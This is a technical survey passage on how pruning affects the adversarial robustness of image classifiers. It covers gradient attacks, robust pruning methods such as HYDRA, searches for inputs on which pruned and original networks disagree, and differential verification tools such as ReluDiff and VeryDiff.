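Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a set limit, called the perturbation budget. For small colour photographs the budget is usually 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is an L∞ budget, meaning that it limits the largest change to any single value. Other budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (L2) or the number of changed pixels (L0).

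Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the network's scores respond to a small change in each input value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and shifts every value by the full budget in the harmful direction. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the margin near (0.6, 0.4) is 7 times the left pixel minus 8 times the right one. FGSM darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one, so a budget of ε lowers the margin from 1.0 to 1.0 − 15ε. The network withstands a budget of 8/255, which leaves a margin of 0.53, but fails just above 17/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the input back whenever it leaves the budget.

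A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. For example, suppose the four-neuron network, which raises an alarm when its output exceeds 10, should not raise one at (2, 1). Neuron 4 is inactive there, so it doesn't affect the gradient, which points along (1, 1). With an L2 budget of 1.4, a full step in that direction raises the output from 6 to 9.96, and the attack fails. Splitting the step into smaller ones doesn't help, because the gradient's direction stays the same. Yet the input (1.73, 2.37) is also within the budget, and it activates neuron 4 and causes a false alarm with an output of 10.1. PGD can find this input by starting from a random point where neuron 4 is already active. Such points make up about a fifth of the allowed region, so careful evaluations restart the attack many times.

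Reusing an attack designed for the original network can also make the pruned network look more robust than it is. With a budget of 1.5, the strongest attack on the original alarm network moves (2, 1) to (1.71, 2.47), where the output is 10.6. A pruned network without neuron 4 outputs 8.4 at that point, so it appears to resist the attack. But an attacker who targets the pruned network can move the input to (3.06, 2.06), also within the budget, and cause a false alarm. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one that targets the network being tested.

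The usual reference test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and sets their parameters automatically. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 methods for pruning networks while keeping them robust. Only 9 of the original evaluations used AutoAttack, although only a few of the methods predate it. When Piras and colleagues reran several methods, adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported under PGD. For TwinRep with 90 per cent of the weights removed, it fell from 49.3 to 42.9 per cent. PGD is a weaker attack, but that may not explain the whole gap, because Piras and colleagues pruned their own networks, sometimes to a slightly different size.

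### Ordinary pruning under attack

Early studies disagreed about whether pruning helps or harms adversarial robustness. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) lists two papers in which robustness stayed the same or improved and three in which it fell.

The effect of pruning depends on how much the developer removes, which explains some of the disagreement. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle found this in a larger experiment, *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021). They trained four image classifiers without attacked images and pruned each one separately by nine rules. In each round they halved the number of remaining weights and retrained the network, until 1/64 of the weights were left. They then attacked every pruned network directly, using one attack for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, with four budgets per attack. The table gives some of the results for ResNet18,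 a mid-sized classifier, on a set of photographs with ten classes, using the rule that removes the smallest weights in the whole network.

| Accuracy (%) | All weights | 1/2 kept | 1/4 kept | 1/8 kept | 1/16 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| L0, 70 pixels | 47.7 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 38.7 | 25.1 |
| L∞, 0.5/255 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 42.8 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 15.8 |

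With 15 of every 16 weights removed, the network is slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary test data but less than half as accurate under the strongest of these L∞ attacks, so a developer who checks only test accuracy would miss the loss.

Mild pruning did little harm and sometimes helped. Across all the attacks on this network, keeping half or a quarter of the weights changed adversarial accuracy by between −2.9 and +3.4 points. Merkle and colleagues recommend looking for such "sweet spots" and suggest that mild pruning removes parts of the network that respond to unusual inputs. But they tested this network on only 256 images, with five training runs, so a gain of two or three points could easily be chance.

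Networks that had lost whole filters withstood the L2 attack better than the original, even at high compression, and the paper offers no explanation. However, filter pruning by magnitude across the whole network lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs to 66.6 per cent when a sixteenth of the network was left.

None of these results makes pruning a defence. When the attacker can change each pixel value by one step out of 255, the original ResNet18 gets only about a third of the images right, and the best pruned version in the table gets 37.7 per cent right. The experiment doesn't show whether data-dependent pruning is riskier, because all nine rules choose weights by their size or at random.

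### Noise and corrupted images

*Lost in Pruning* does compare the two kinds of rule, but on noisy and corrupted images, not attacked ones. It measures a network's prune potential, the largest share of the network that a developer can remove while keeping the error rate within 0.5 percentage points of the original network's on the same kind of images. For example, if the original misclassifies 8 per cent of clean images and 25 per cent of foggy ones, the prune potential on foggy images is the largest share that a developer can remove while keeping the error on them at or below 25.5 per cent.

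The researchers repeatedly pruned and retrained networks using four rules. Two need only the weights; one keeps the largest weights, and the other keeps the filters with the largest norms. The other two rules, SiPP and the filter method of 2019, calculate sensitivities from sample inputs. The corrupted test images contained noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions of medium severity. The first three networks in the table classify CIFAR-10 images, and the last classifies ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives the prune potential in per cent, first on ordinary images and then averaged over the corruptions.

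| Network | Largest weights | SiPP (uses data) | Largest filters | Filter sensitivity (uses data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9 → 66.7 | 86.4 → 70.4 | 65.0 → 55.3 | 66.5 → 53.9 |
| VGG16 | 98.0 → 80.9 | 98.0 → 80.7 | 85.4 → 66.3 | 95.0 → 77.9 |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0 → 95.7 | 95.3 → 94.1 | 86.2 → 75.7 | 86.9 → 86.6 |
| ResNet18 | 85.8 → 63.6 | 81.6 → 57.8 | 13.7 → 13.5 | 30.4 → 22.5 |

Across the paper's nine networks, the prune potential fell by an average of 16.3 points with the largest-weights rule and 15.6 with SiPP. For filter pruning, the average fall was 9.9 points without data and 10.5 with data. These results are not evidence that the rules based on data are more brittle. On corrupted images, the sensitivity method could remove more filters than the simpler rule in eight of the nine networks. Part of that advantage probably comes from how the sensitivity method divides the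 pruning among layers, since the simpler rule removes the same share from each.

All four methods retrain the network on the full training set after every round, for as long as the original training took. This limits what the comparison can show in the dispute about data, because so much retraining makes all four pruned networks depend on data and can make up for many differences between the rules' choices.

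The averages also hide the results on the worst corruptions. For most of the networks, at least one corruption reduced the prune potential to zero, meaning that even the lightest pruning tested lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Strong enough random noise had the same effect on ResNet20, although people could still recognise the images easily. By contrast, WRN16-8, a wide and fairly shallow network, kept a potential of 90 per cent on its worst corruption when the researchers removed the smallest weights. VGG16 has the same potential on ordinary images but fell to zero on its worst corruption, so a developer could not have told from test accuracy which of the two was safer to prune.

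Training on corrupted images recovered much of the loss. When the researchers included some of the corruptions in training and retraining, the average weight-pruning potential of VGG16 on the other corruptions rose from 80.9 to 97.0 per cent. But every broad type of corruption appeared in both groups, so the network had trained on corruptions similar to those in the test. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses on very different corruptions or on adversarial inputs. They advise developers not to prune at all if the data may shift unexpectedly after deployment. That is stricter than their own results require for a network like WRN16-8, but it is sensible for a developer who hasn't tested for such shifts.

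Accuracy can also fall more for some classes than for others. *Selective Brain Damage* (Hooker et al., 2019) examined this effect. A developer can check for it by comparing the accuracy of the original and pruned networks on each class.

### HYDRA: choosing weights by attacking the network

The pruning rules so far do not account for attacks. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the weights that help the network most while it is under attack. The method has five steps.

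1. It trains the original network by adversarial training. PGD alters the training images, and the network learns to classify the altered versions.
2. It gives each weight θ an importance score, which starts at √(6/fan-in) · θ / max|θ|. Fan-in is the number of inputs that each neuron in the layer receives, and max|θ| is the size of the layer's largest weight.
3. It freezes the weights and trains only the scores. For each batch of images, it switches on only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, attacks this reduced network with PGD, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Weights that are switched off also get new scores, so they can return.
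4. After 20 passes through the training data, it deletes every weight outside the top group.
5. It fine-tunes the surviving weights by adversarial training for 100 passes.

Suppose the four-neuron network should raise an alarm on (1, 3), and the attack produces this input while neuron 4 is switched off. The network then outputs 8 and misses the alarm. Switching neuron 4 back on would lower the loss, so HYDRA increases its score, whereas CoreNet gave it a score of zero. HYDRA does this only if the attack reaches inputs that activate the neuron, so the result depends on the attack budget.

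Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with magnitude pruning, starting from the same network and using adversarial fine-tuning for both. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Weights removed | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (original: 82.7 / 51.9) | 90% | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| | 95% | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
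| | 99% | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| WRN-28-4 (original: 85.6 / 57.2) | 90% | 82.8 / 53.8 | 83.7 / 55.2 |
| | 95% | 79.3 / 48.8 | 82.7 / 54.2 |
| | 99% | 66.6 / 36.1 | 75.6 / 47.3 |

The pruning method that uses data did better than the one that does not when both were tested at equal size under the same attack, and its lead grew with compression. Using data therefore does not necessarily make pruning less safe, since a rule based on data can protect against attacks included in that data.

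HYDRA still relies heavily on weight size, because its starting scores rank the weights in each layer exactly as magnitude pruning would. Optimizing the scores against the attack then corrects this ranking. With random starting scores, VGG16 with 90 per cent of its weights removed reached only about 45 per cent accuracy under attack, worse than with plain magnitude pruning. HYDRA also needs far more data than the few hundred inputs of a typical calibration sample. Its benefit became substantial only from about 5,000 training images and kept growing with more.

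Pruning still causes large losses of accuracy under attack on harder tasks. When HYDRA removed 95 per cent of ResNet-50's weights, the network's accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 32.0 to 21.4 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for magnitude pruning. Removing whole filters reduced accuracy more. When half of VGG16's filters were removed, its accuracy under attack fell from about 51 per cent to 38.0 per cent with HYDRA and 34.7 per cent with magnitude pruning.

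HYDRA's protection depends on the attack used in training, here small L∞ changes. The researchers tested the pruned networks with up to 1,000 PGD steps, 100 restarts and other attacks, and found the same pattern as for unpruned networks. They also combined HYDRA with training methods that support proofs of robustness. One of them, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies that no change within a small limit can alter the answer. With 99 per cent of VGG16's weights removed, HYDRA's network had a certified accuracy of 54.4 per cent, against 44.1 per cent for magnitude pruning. This certificate applies to the fine-tuned network, which the coreset theorems don't cover.

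In one experiment, HYDRA pruned a VGG16 that had been trained without attacked images and had 0 per cent accuracy under attack. It deleted half of the weights and left the others unchanged. The remaining network classified 43.5 per cent of attacked images correctly, so choosing which weights to delete was enough to create robustness.

This result also shows why a small approximation error can conflict with robustness. The original network fails on some altered version of every image it was tested on. A pruned network that withstands the attack must give different answers from the original on many of those altered images, which a tight worst-case guarantee would not allow.

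### Removing features that attacks distort

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, prune neurons and filters during adversarial training. They trace a network's weakness to the internal values that an attack disturbs most. They define a neuron's vulnerability as the average absolute difference between its output on an ordinary input and on the attacked version of that input, and the network's vulnerability as the average over its neurons, layer by layer.

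For each batch of training images, the method uses PGD on the current network to create attacked images, then updates a mask and the network's weights. The mask gives each neuron or filter a learned probability of being kept. The method adjusts the mask to lower the loss on the attacked images, with a penalty that pushes it to remove more. It adjusts the weights to lower the ordinary training loss on clean and attacked images plus λ times the network's vulnerability, where λ sets how much stability counts.

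In the alarm network, the attack that moves (2, 1) to (1.73, 2.37) changes the outputs of the four neurons by 0.27, 1.37, 1.10 and 0.64. Neuron 2's output changes the most, but neuron 4 has an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes 1.9 of the 4.1 increase in the final output. If neither input should trigger an alarm, deleting neuron 4 removes the false alarm. The mask can lead to this deletion because it depends on the loss on attacked inputs, whereas the vulnerability measure does not include outgoing weights.

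The neuron coreset of Mussay and colleagues would most likely keep neuron 4 because an attacker can make it contribute so much. This is the right choice if the developer wants to preserve the original network's behaviour, unless that behaviour is what makes the network vulnerable.

Madaan and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences on three image data sets, and higher ordinary accuracy than adversarial training on the two CIFAR sets, using a fraction of the original parameters. Their vulnerability measure is weaker evidence than these accuracies, because a deleted neuron always outputs zero and so counts as perfectly stable. Deleting every neuron would therefore reduce the measured vulnerability to zero, even though the network would be useless.

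### Pruning for robustness without data

A company that buys a trained network often doesn't get the training data and can't fine-tune after pruning. Meng, Teo and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Robustness-preserving Data-free Neural Network Pruning*, designed a method for this case. It deletes a neuron i and lets a similar neuron j in the same layer take over, by adding i's outgoing weights to j's. The sum entering neuron k in the next layer then changes by

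w_ik (a_j − a_i),

where a_i and a_j are the outputs of the two neurons and w_ik is the deleted neuron's weight into k.

The method uses the permitted range of each input value, such as 0 to 1 for pixels, to calculate a range for every neuron and for the change that each deletion causes. It then tracks that change through to the final scores. Suppose the inputs of the four-neuron network lie between 0 and 3. If neuron 1 takes over from neuron 2, the output changes by somewhere between −3 and 3. If neuron 3 takes over from neuron 4, the calculated range runs from −9 to 18. The second deletion looks much riskier, so a rule that minimises the width of the range would keep neuron 4 without using any sample inputs.

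These ranges would be a worst-case guarantee if every step of the calculation covered all possible changes. They are also loose, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. For non-negative inputs, neuron 3 always outputs at least as much as neuron 4, so the change can never be negative. Meng and colleagues use the ranges to choose which neurons to delete.

Their score combines two quantities. The first is the total width of the ranges of the network's outputs. The second is an entropy meant to be low when the ranges are alike, on the reasoning that shifting all outputs equally leaves the answer unchanged. The method considers the most similar pairs of neurons first. It always accepts a deletion whose score E′ is no higher than the last accepted score E, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−(E′ − E)/T), where T falls from 1 to 0 as pruning proceeds. Occasionally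 accepting a worse deletion is meant to keep the search from getting stuck.

Both parts of the score have problems. The method passes each quantity through a sigmoid function, which flattens large values. With the standard sigmoid, the widths of 6 and 27 from the example become 0.9975 and 1.0000. At the start of the search, with the weighting Meng and colleagues chose for ReLU networks, the method would accept the riskier deletion more than 99 per cent of the time. The entropy, as printed, is zero when no two ranges are alike, which is lower than the 0.95 it gives for ten nearly identical ranges. Even identical ranges don't imply equal shifts, since two scores that can each change by up to 5 may move in opposite directions.

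Meng and colleagues tested six small networks by counting the images that each classified correctly both before and after an FGSM attack. For the two networks with two classes, removing 80 per cent of the neurons in the fully connected layers barely changed this count. The four networks for digits and small photographs kept at least half of their robustness after losing 60 per cent of those neurons. Their pruning method preserved up to 50 per cent more robustness than deleting neurons in a single pass by similarity alone.

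FGSM takes only one step, however, and a network that withstands it may fail against PGD or AutoAttack. The rival method also uses no data, so the experiment doesn't show how data-free pruning compares with pruning that uses data. Data-free pruning is still possible when there is no data at all, but losing up to half the robustness is a serious drawback.

### Robust pruning methods under the same attack

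Piras and colleagues built a benchmark to test many of these methods in the same way. They obtained working code for 11 of them, pruned 168 networks and ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on the whole test set. They also tested magnitude pruning, because they found that papers proposing complicated rules rarely compare them with a simple one. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the methods that remove single weights.

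| Method | ResNet18: 90% removed | 95% | 99% | VGG16: 90% removed | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 39.7 | 37.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Magnitude with LAMP | 42.2 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| MAD | 41.1 | 39.0 | 29.3 | 39.8 | 38.1 | 25.9 |
| HYDRA | 43.3 | 42.5 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 35.6 |
| HARP | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| FlyingBird | 46.5 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 40.5 |

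LAMP decides how much to remove from each layer using only the weights. MAD uses attacked images to estimate how much each weight matters. Like HYDRA, HARP learns importance scores, but it also learns how much to remove from each layer. FlyingBird prunes during adversarial training, removing the smallest weights and restoring removed weights that have large gradients.

HYDRA beats plain magnitude pruning in every column, confirming the HYDRA paper's result under a stronger test. But LAMP closes about half to four-fifths of the gap without using any data, so much of the improvement that seems to come from scoring each weight better can come from choosing better how much to prune from each layer. Piras and colleagues make the same point about HARP and FlyingBird, which both adjust how much they remove from each layer. These are the only two methods that stay above 40 per cent accuracy with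 99 per cent of the weights removed.

MAD uses attacked images and still does worse than LAMP in five of the six columns. The benchmark may understate MAD's performance, since Piras and colleagues fell about 5 points short when they tried to reproduce its published results on CIFAR-10. The methods also start from different networks. Before pruning, HARP's ResNet18 had an adversarial accuracy of 49.5 per cent, HYDRA's 46.9 and MAD's 43.5, so differences of a few points between methods don't necessarily come from the pruning.

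HYDRA's comparison with magnitude pruning, in its own paper and in the benchmark, comes closest to testing the claim by Mussay and colleagues that data-dependent pruning makes networks vulnerable, and it suggests the opposite. However, their claim concerns rules that use only ordinary data, while HYDRA uses attacked images. The benchmark's published results include no network pruned with CoreNet, SiPP or a neuron coreset, so they don't test the claim directly. A direct test would have to prune one trained network to the same size in two ways, with a neuron coreset and with sensitivities from ordinary images, then attack both versions directly, before and after fine-tuning.

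The best method also depends on the attacker's budget. Piras and colleagues used a second attack, which looks for the smallest harmful change to each image, to plot accuracy against the size of the change. HARP was the most robust for small changes, FlyingBird only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA for larger ones. A developer who picks a method from the table is therefore assuming that the attacker will use the standard research budget.

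Among the four methods that remove whole filters, TwinRep did best on CIFAR-10. With 90 per cent of the filter parameters removed, its ResNet18 reached 44.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other three methods ranged from 28.6 to 41.6 per cent. With only half of them removed, TwinRep reached 45.6 per cent. TwinRep trains each weight as the product of two numbers, which tends to shrink unneeded weights, and then removes the smallest. These figures are for methods available in 2024, tested on small images, and the benchmark's public leaderboard accepts newer methods.

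## Searching for inputs where the pruned network departs from the original, and proving there are none

Suppose an original network and its pruned version each classify 40 of 100 attacked images correctly. Both have an adversarial accuracy of 40 per cent, whether they fail on the same 60 images or pruning added 40 failures and removed 40 others. Comparing the results image by image doesn't show which failures pruning caused either, because an attack usually alters each image differently for each network. To find those failures, a developer has to run both networks on the same altered input and look for disagreement inputs, on which the two give different answers.

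### Mistakes that only the compressed network makes

*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) describes companies that keep thousands of compressed versions of a network for different phones and cameras, but typically validate and debug only the original. This testing misses inputs that fool a compressed version but not the original.

Test accuracy also hides many of these mistakes, because inputs that only the compressed network gets right offset them in the average. Hao and colleagues compared ResNet50 with a quantized version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. On 30,000 ordinary photographs, accuracy fell only from 72.1 to 70.1 per cent, but the quantized network got 1,510 photographs wrong that the original got right, and 925 right that the original got wrong.

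A disagreement search starts from an ordinary input x and looks for the altered input x′ that drives the two networks furthest apart:

maximise D(f(x′), g(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Here f is the original network, g is the pruned one, r is the largest change allowed, and D measures how far apart their outputs are.

The choice of D matters because a search for the largest approximation error can miss inputs where the two networks give different answers. Suppose we remove neuron 4 from the four-neuron network that raises an alarm when its output exceeds 10. Within a distance of 1.5 from (2, 1), the original and pruned networks' outputs differ most at (0.94, 2.06), where they are 9.4 and 6.0, so neither network raises an alarm. At (1.71, 2.47), the outputs are closer together, at 10.6 and 8.4, but only the original raises an alarm.

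### Searching with the weights of both networks

The search by Hao and colleagues, called DIVA, looks for new mistakes directly. If y is the correct label, it maximises

p_f(y) − c · p_g(y),

where p_f(y) and p_g(y) are the probabilities that the original and the compressed network give to that label. The constant c sets how much the search cares about fooling the compressed network compared with leaving the original unaffected. The method follows the gradient of this quantity in small steps, as PGD does for a single network, so it needs the weights of both networks.

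The researchers pruned individual weights from three image classifiers, reducing the models to a third of their size, and then fine-tuned them. They searched for adversarial versions of photographs that all the networks classified correctly, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. For at least 97.8 per cent of the photographs, they found a version that fooled the pruned network but not the original. Networks that were both pruned and quantized were no more resistant to the attack.

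An ordinary attack on the pruned network would also have exposed many of these failures. On quantized networks, PGD fooled the compressed version but not the original for 30.2 to 50.9 per cent of the photographs, compared with 92.3 to 97 per cent for DIVA. The gap between the two attacks was much smaller on pruned networks. Hao and colleagues suggest that pruning changes the weights more than quantization does, so an attack on the pruned network is less likely to fool the original. If so, a developer who already runs an ordinary attack test mainly needs to run the same altered images through the original network too.

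The pruned networks also often disagreed with the originals before any attack. On 17.1 to 33.5 per cent of images, one network was right and the other wrong. A developer could have found this by comparing their answers on ordinary test images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how easily a search finds disagreements when a pruned network closely matches the original.

Where the search starts can matter more for such a network. In the alarm example, the two networks give the same output at and around (2, 1), so the gradient of their difference is zero there and a search started at that point has no direction to follow. Random restarts can help, as they do for PGD. Hao and colleagues started from the unaltered image, which probably sufficed because fine-tuning had changed weights throughout their pruned networks.

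Adversarial training made disagreements harder to find. The researchers quantized an adversarially trained ResNet50 and attacked it again. PGD fooled the quantized network but not the original on 10.5 per cent of images, and DIVA did so on 12.8 per cent, although a different value of c made DIVA more successful. The researchers think adversarial training leaves less room between the two networks' decision boundaries. They did not repeat the test on a pruned network.

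### Searching with the outputs alone

Software for phones often runs a compressed network without exposing its gradients or internal values. A developer can still give the original and compressed networks the same input and compare their outputs. Software engineers call this differential testing, and *DeepXplore* (2017) was an early application to neural networks. It found that inputs on which two networks disagree are harder to find when the networks' decision boundaries are more similar.

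*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DFLARE, a tool that uses only the probabilities each network outputs. It starts from an image on which the networks agree and applies one alteration at a time. It favours altered images that make the outputs differ more or produce a new pair of outputs. It also learns which alterations tend to help and picks those more often.

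Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 compressed networks, made by pruning, quantization or distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The tool found a disagreement from every starting image. It took an average of 0.52 seconds and about 25 queries per disagreement, so a developer could run it on thousands of images. An earlier tool, DiffChaser, needed more than 52 seconds and 3,600 queries. They attribute part of the difference to DiffChaser's search rule, which favors inputs on which one of the networks is unsure. The two networks may still agree on such inputs.

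| Search | Compression tested | Access to the networks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVA (Hao and colleagues) | Pruning, with or without quantization | Weights of both | 97.8% or more |
| DIVA | Quantization | Weights of both | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA with a substitute for the original | Quantization | Weights of the compressed network | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA with substitutes for both | Quantization | No weights | 30.3–77.2% |
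| DFLARE (Tian and colleagues) | Pruning, quantization and distillation | Output probabilities of both | 100% |
| DiffChaser, as tested by its rivals | Pruning, quantization and distillation | Output probabilities of both | Below 90% in some CIFAR-10 cases, about 20% on ImageNet |

The success rates for DIVA and DFLARE are not comparable, because DIVA succeeds only if the original network is still right and the compressed one is wrong, while DFLARE counts any difference in their answers. Some of the images DFLARE finds may therefore show the pruned network correcting a mistake the original made, so a developer should look at them.

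The figures for DiffChaser come from the makers of a competing tool. The networks that Tian and colleagues list from DiffChaser's own experiments all used 8-bit quantization. *DiverGet* (2022), another search tool for quantized networks, also reports more disagreements and a higher success rate than DiffChaser. In its tests, DiffChaser found the first disagreement sooner on one network and later on another.

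Tools like these need suitable starting images. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a generative network to produce test images on which two classifiers disagree. The method is designed for choosing between any classifiers of similar accuracy, so it isn't specific to compression.

Developers can use disagreement inputs to repair the compressed network. Tian and colleagues trained a small extra network that takes the compressed network's probabilities as input and predicts the original's answer. The repair was useful but incomplete, correcting at most 48.48 per cent of the known disagreements. DFLARE also became less effective against the repaired networks.

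A search that finds nothing may have stopped too soon, especially if the networks are very similar. To rule out disagreements, a developer needs a bound that covers every input in the region.

### Bounding the difference from layer to layer

Differential verification calculates how far apart the outputs of two networks can be within a box of inputs, where each input number has a lower and an upper limit. It analyzes both networks together, layer by layer, and keeps a range for the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced the method.

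Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x + 0.1y). Pruning deletes the weight on y, and fine-tuning then raises the weight on x to 2.1, so the pruned neuron computes ReLU(2.1x). In the box, x ranges from −1 to 1 and y from 0 to 1. A developer wants to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than 0.15 there.

Finding the range of each neuron separately gives far too wide a bound on their difference. Both neurons output values between 0 and 2.1, so subtracting the ranges puts the difference between −2.1 and 2.1. This bound allows for cases where x is 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other, although both always receive the same input.

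Differential verification subtracts the sums first:

(2x + 0.1y) − 2.1x = −0.1x + 0.1y.

This lies between −0.1 and 0.2. ReLU can shrink the difference between two sums, but it can't enlarge it or reverse its sign, so the difference between the outputs also lies between −0.1 and 0.2. The bound has fallen from 2.1 to 0.2, which is still above the developer's limit of 0.15.

The next step is to split the box at x = 0 and treat each half separately.

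- For x between −1 and 0, the pruned neuron is always off. The original neuron's sum is at most 0.1, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1.
- For x between 0 and 1, both neurons are always on. The difference is exactly −0.1x + 0.1y, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

The two halves together cover the whole box, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.1. No smaller bound is possible, because the difference is exactly 0.1 at x = 0, y = 1. Splitting helps because a ReLU that is always on or always off in a smaller box needs no approximation.

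In a deeper network, each connection passes on the difference from earlier layers and adds a new one if pruning changed its weight. Let a and a′ be the outputs of a neuron in the original and the pruned network, and w and w′ the weights that carry them forward. Then

w a − w′ a′ = w′ (a − a′) + (w − w′) a.

The first term is the old difference multiplied by the pruned network's weight, and the second comes from the change in the weight. If pruning deletes the connection, w′ is zero and only w a remains. The verifier then only has to bound how large the original neuron's output can get within the box.

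In the four-neuron example, the pruned network lacks neuron 4. If each number in the input (2, 1) may change by up to 0.4, neuron 4's sum lies between −1.8 and −0.2. The neuron therefore never fires, which proves that the two networks give the same output for all of these inputs. If each number may change by up to 1, the sum can reach 1, and since the outgoing weight is 3, the outputs can differ by 3.

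A box can be split in many ways when the network has many inputs. Paulsen and colleagues estimate how strongly each input affects the difference between the networks, multiply that estimate by the width of the input's range, and split the range of the input with the largest product. If the bound is still too loose, their tool, ReluDiff, also tries some concrete inputs in the box. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it reaches the time limit with the question still open.

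### Network sizes, boxes and running times

ReluDiff was much faster than two existing tools for checking a single network. Paulsen and colleagues adapted those tools to compare two networks by joining the networks into one. In a simple test with two identical networks, ReluDiff proved in under a second that they were the same, while one of the other tools ran for several hours without an answer and the other could not prove it. Of 842 problems, ReluDiff proved 745, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413.

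*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened the bounds with two changes. When a neuron might be either on or off, ReluDiff often replaces a formula in the inputs with fixed upper and lower limits. NeuroDiff instead uses sloping limits, which still depend on the inputs. It also gives some uncertain differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. On a small example network with rounded weights, subtracting separate ranges allowed a difference of up to 21.8. ReluDiff reduced this bound to 3.1 and NeuroDiff to 1.7.

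The table shows results for networks that classify handwritten digits. Each test covered 100 boxes, each around one image. The goal was to keep the difference in score below 1, where scores typically range from −10 to 10.

| Tool | Hidden layers | Change allowed in each image | Boxes proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff | 3 layers of 100 neurons | Every pixel, by up to 3/255 | 100 | 29 seconds |
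| ReluDiff | 2 layers of 512 neurons | Every pixel, by up to 3/255 | 100 | 78 seconds |
| ReluDiff | 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | Every pixel, by up to 3/255 | 22 | 39 hours |
| NeuroDiff | 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 21 random pixels, without limit | 100 | 17 minutes |
| NeuroDiff | 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 27 random pixels, without limit | 83 | 14 hours |

ReluDiff spent almost all of the 39 hours on the 78 boxes it failed to prove within its limit of 30 minutes per box. The others averaged about a minute each. NeuroDiff also slowed down suddenly, taking about 50 times as long when 27 pixels could change instead of 21, and it still left 17 boxes undecided.

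When every pixel could change, NeuroDiff worked for changes of up to 6/255 on the largest network. Before any splitting, its average bound on the difference was 0.20 for changes of 3/255, 0.79 for 6/255 and 1.30 for 8/255. So even on a network for small grey images, the bound from a single pass was too loose on average to prove a difference below 1 at 8/255, the usual attack budget.

We can learn little about pruning from these results, because both papers tested networks whose weights had been cut from 32 to 16 bits. That reduction usually changes a weight by less than 0.1 per cent, whereas pruning changes a deleted weight by 100 per cent, so w − w′ in the formula above is the entire weight. Paulsen and Wang correctly point out that their method covers pruning if the developer keeps the original layout and sets the deleted weights to zero. But the bounds would normally be much wider for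 a pruned network, and the true difference may itself exceed 1.

Newer work does test pruned networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool for networks that have been pruned and retrained. It represents the possible values of a layer with zonotopes, which are stretched and slanted boxes that can record how neurons vary together. VeryDiff tracks one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between their values.

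The tests of VeryDiff include pruned networks that classify the sprays of particles produced by collisions at CERN. On these networks, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks, was more than 300-fold. This is good evidence that tracking the difference between two networks directly is faster when their weights are similar, but it doesn't show that the method can handle networks as large as VGG16 or ResNet50.

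### Proving that the answers agree

A small difference in the scores doesn't guarantee that both networks choose the same class, because the gap between the original's top two scores may be even smaller. The earlier checker in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) could therefore prove either that the difference in the scores stays within a limit or that both networks choose the same class everywhere in the box.

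Teuber and colleagues prove that the second property is as hard to check as the first. Both problems are coNP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. They also found that tracking the difference doesn't help with the second property. Suppose the original network scores class A at least as high as class B, and pruning can lower A's lead by up to 1. A's lead in the pruned network is then at least −1, which doesn't settle which class scores higher. Even if pruning could lower the lead by at most 0.01, the bound would still allow a negative lead.

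In many cases, no proof of identical answers is possible because pruning changes some of them. The search by Hao and colleagues found a disagreement near at least 97.8 per cent of the photographs it started from, so no verifier could certify identical answers in those regions.

Teuber and colleagues instead require the same answer only where the original network is confident. Classifiers commonly turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the original gives a class a probability of at least δ, where δ is at least 0.5, its score must exceed every other score by at least

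ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

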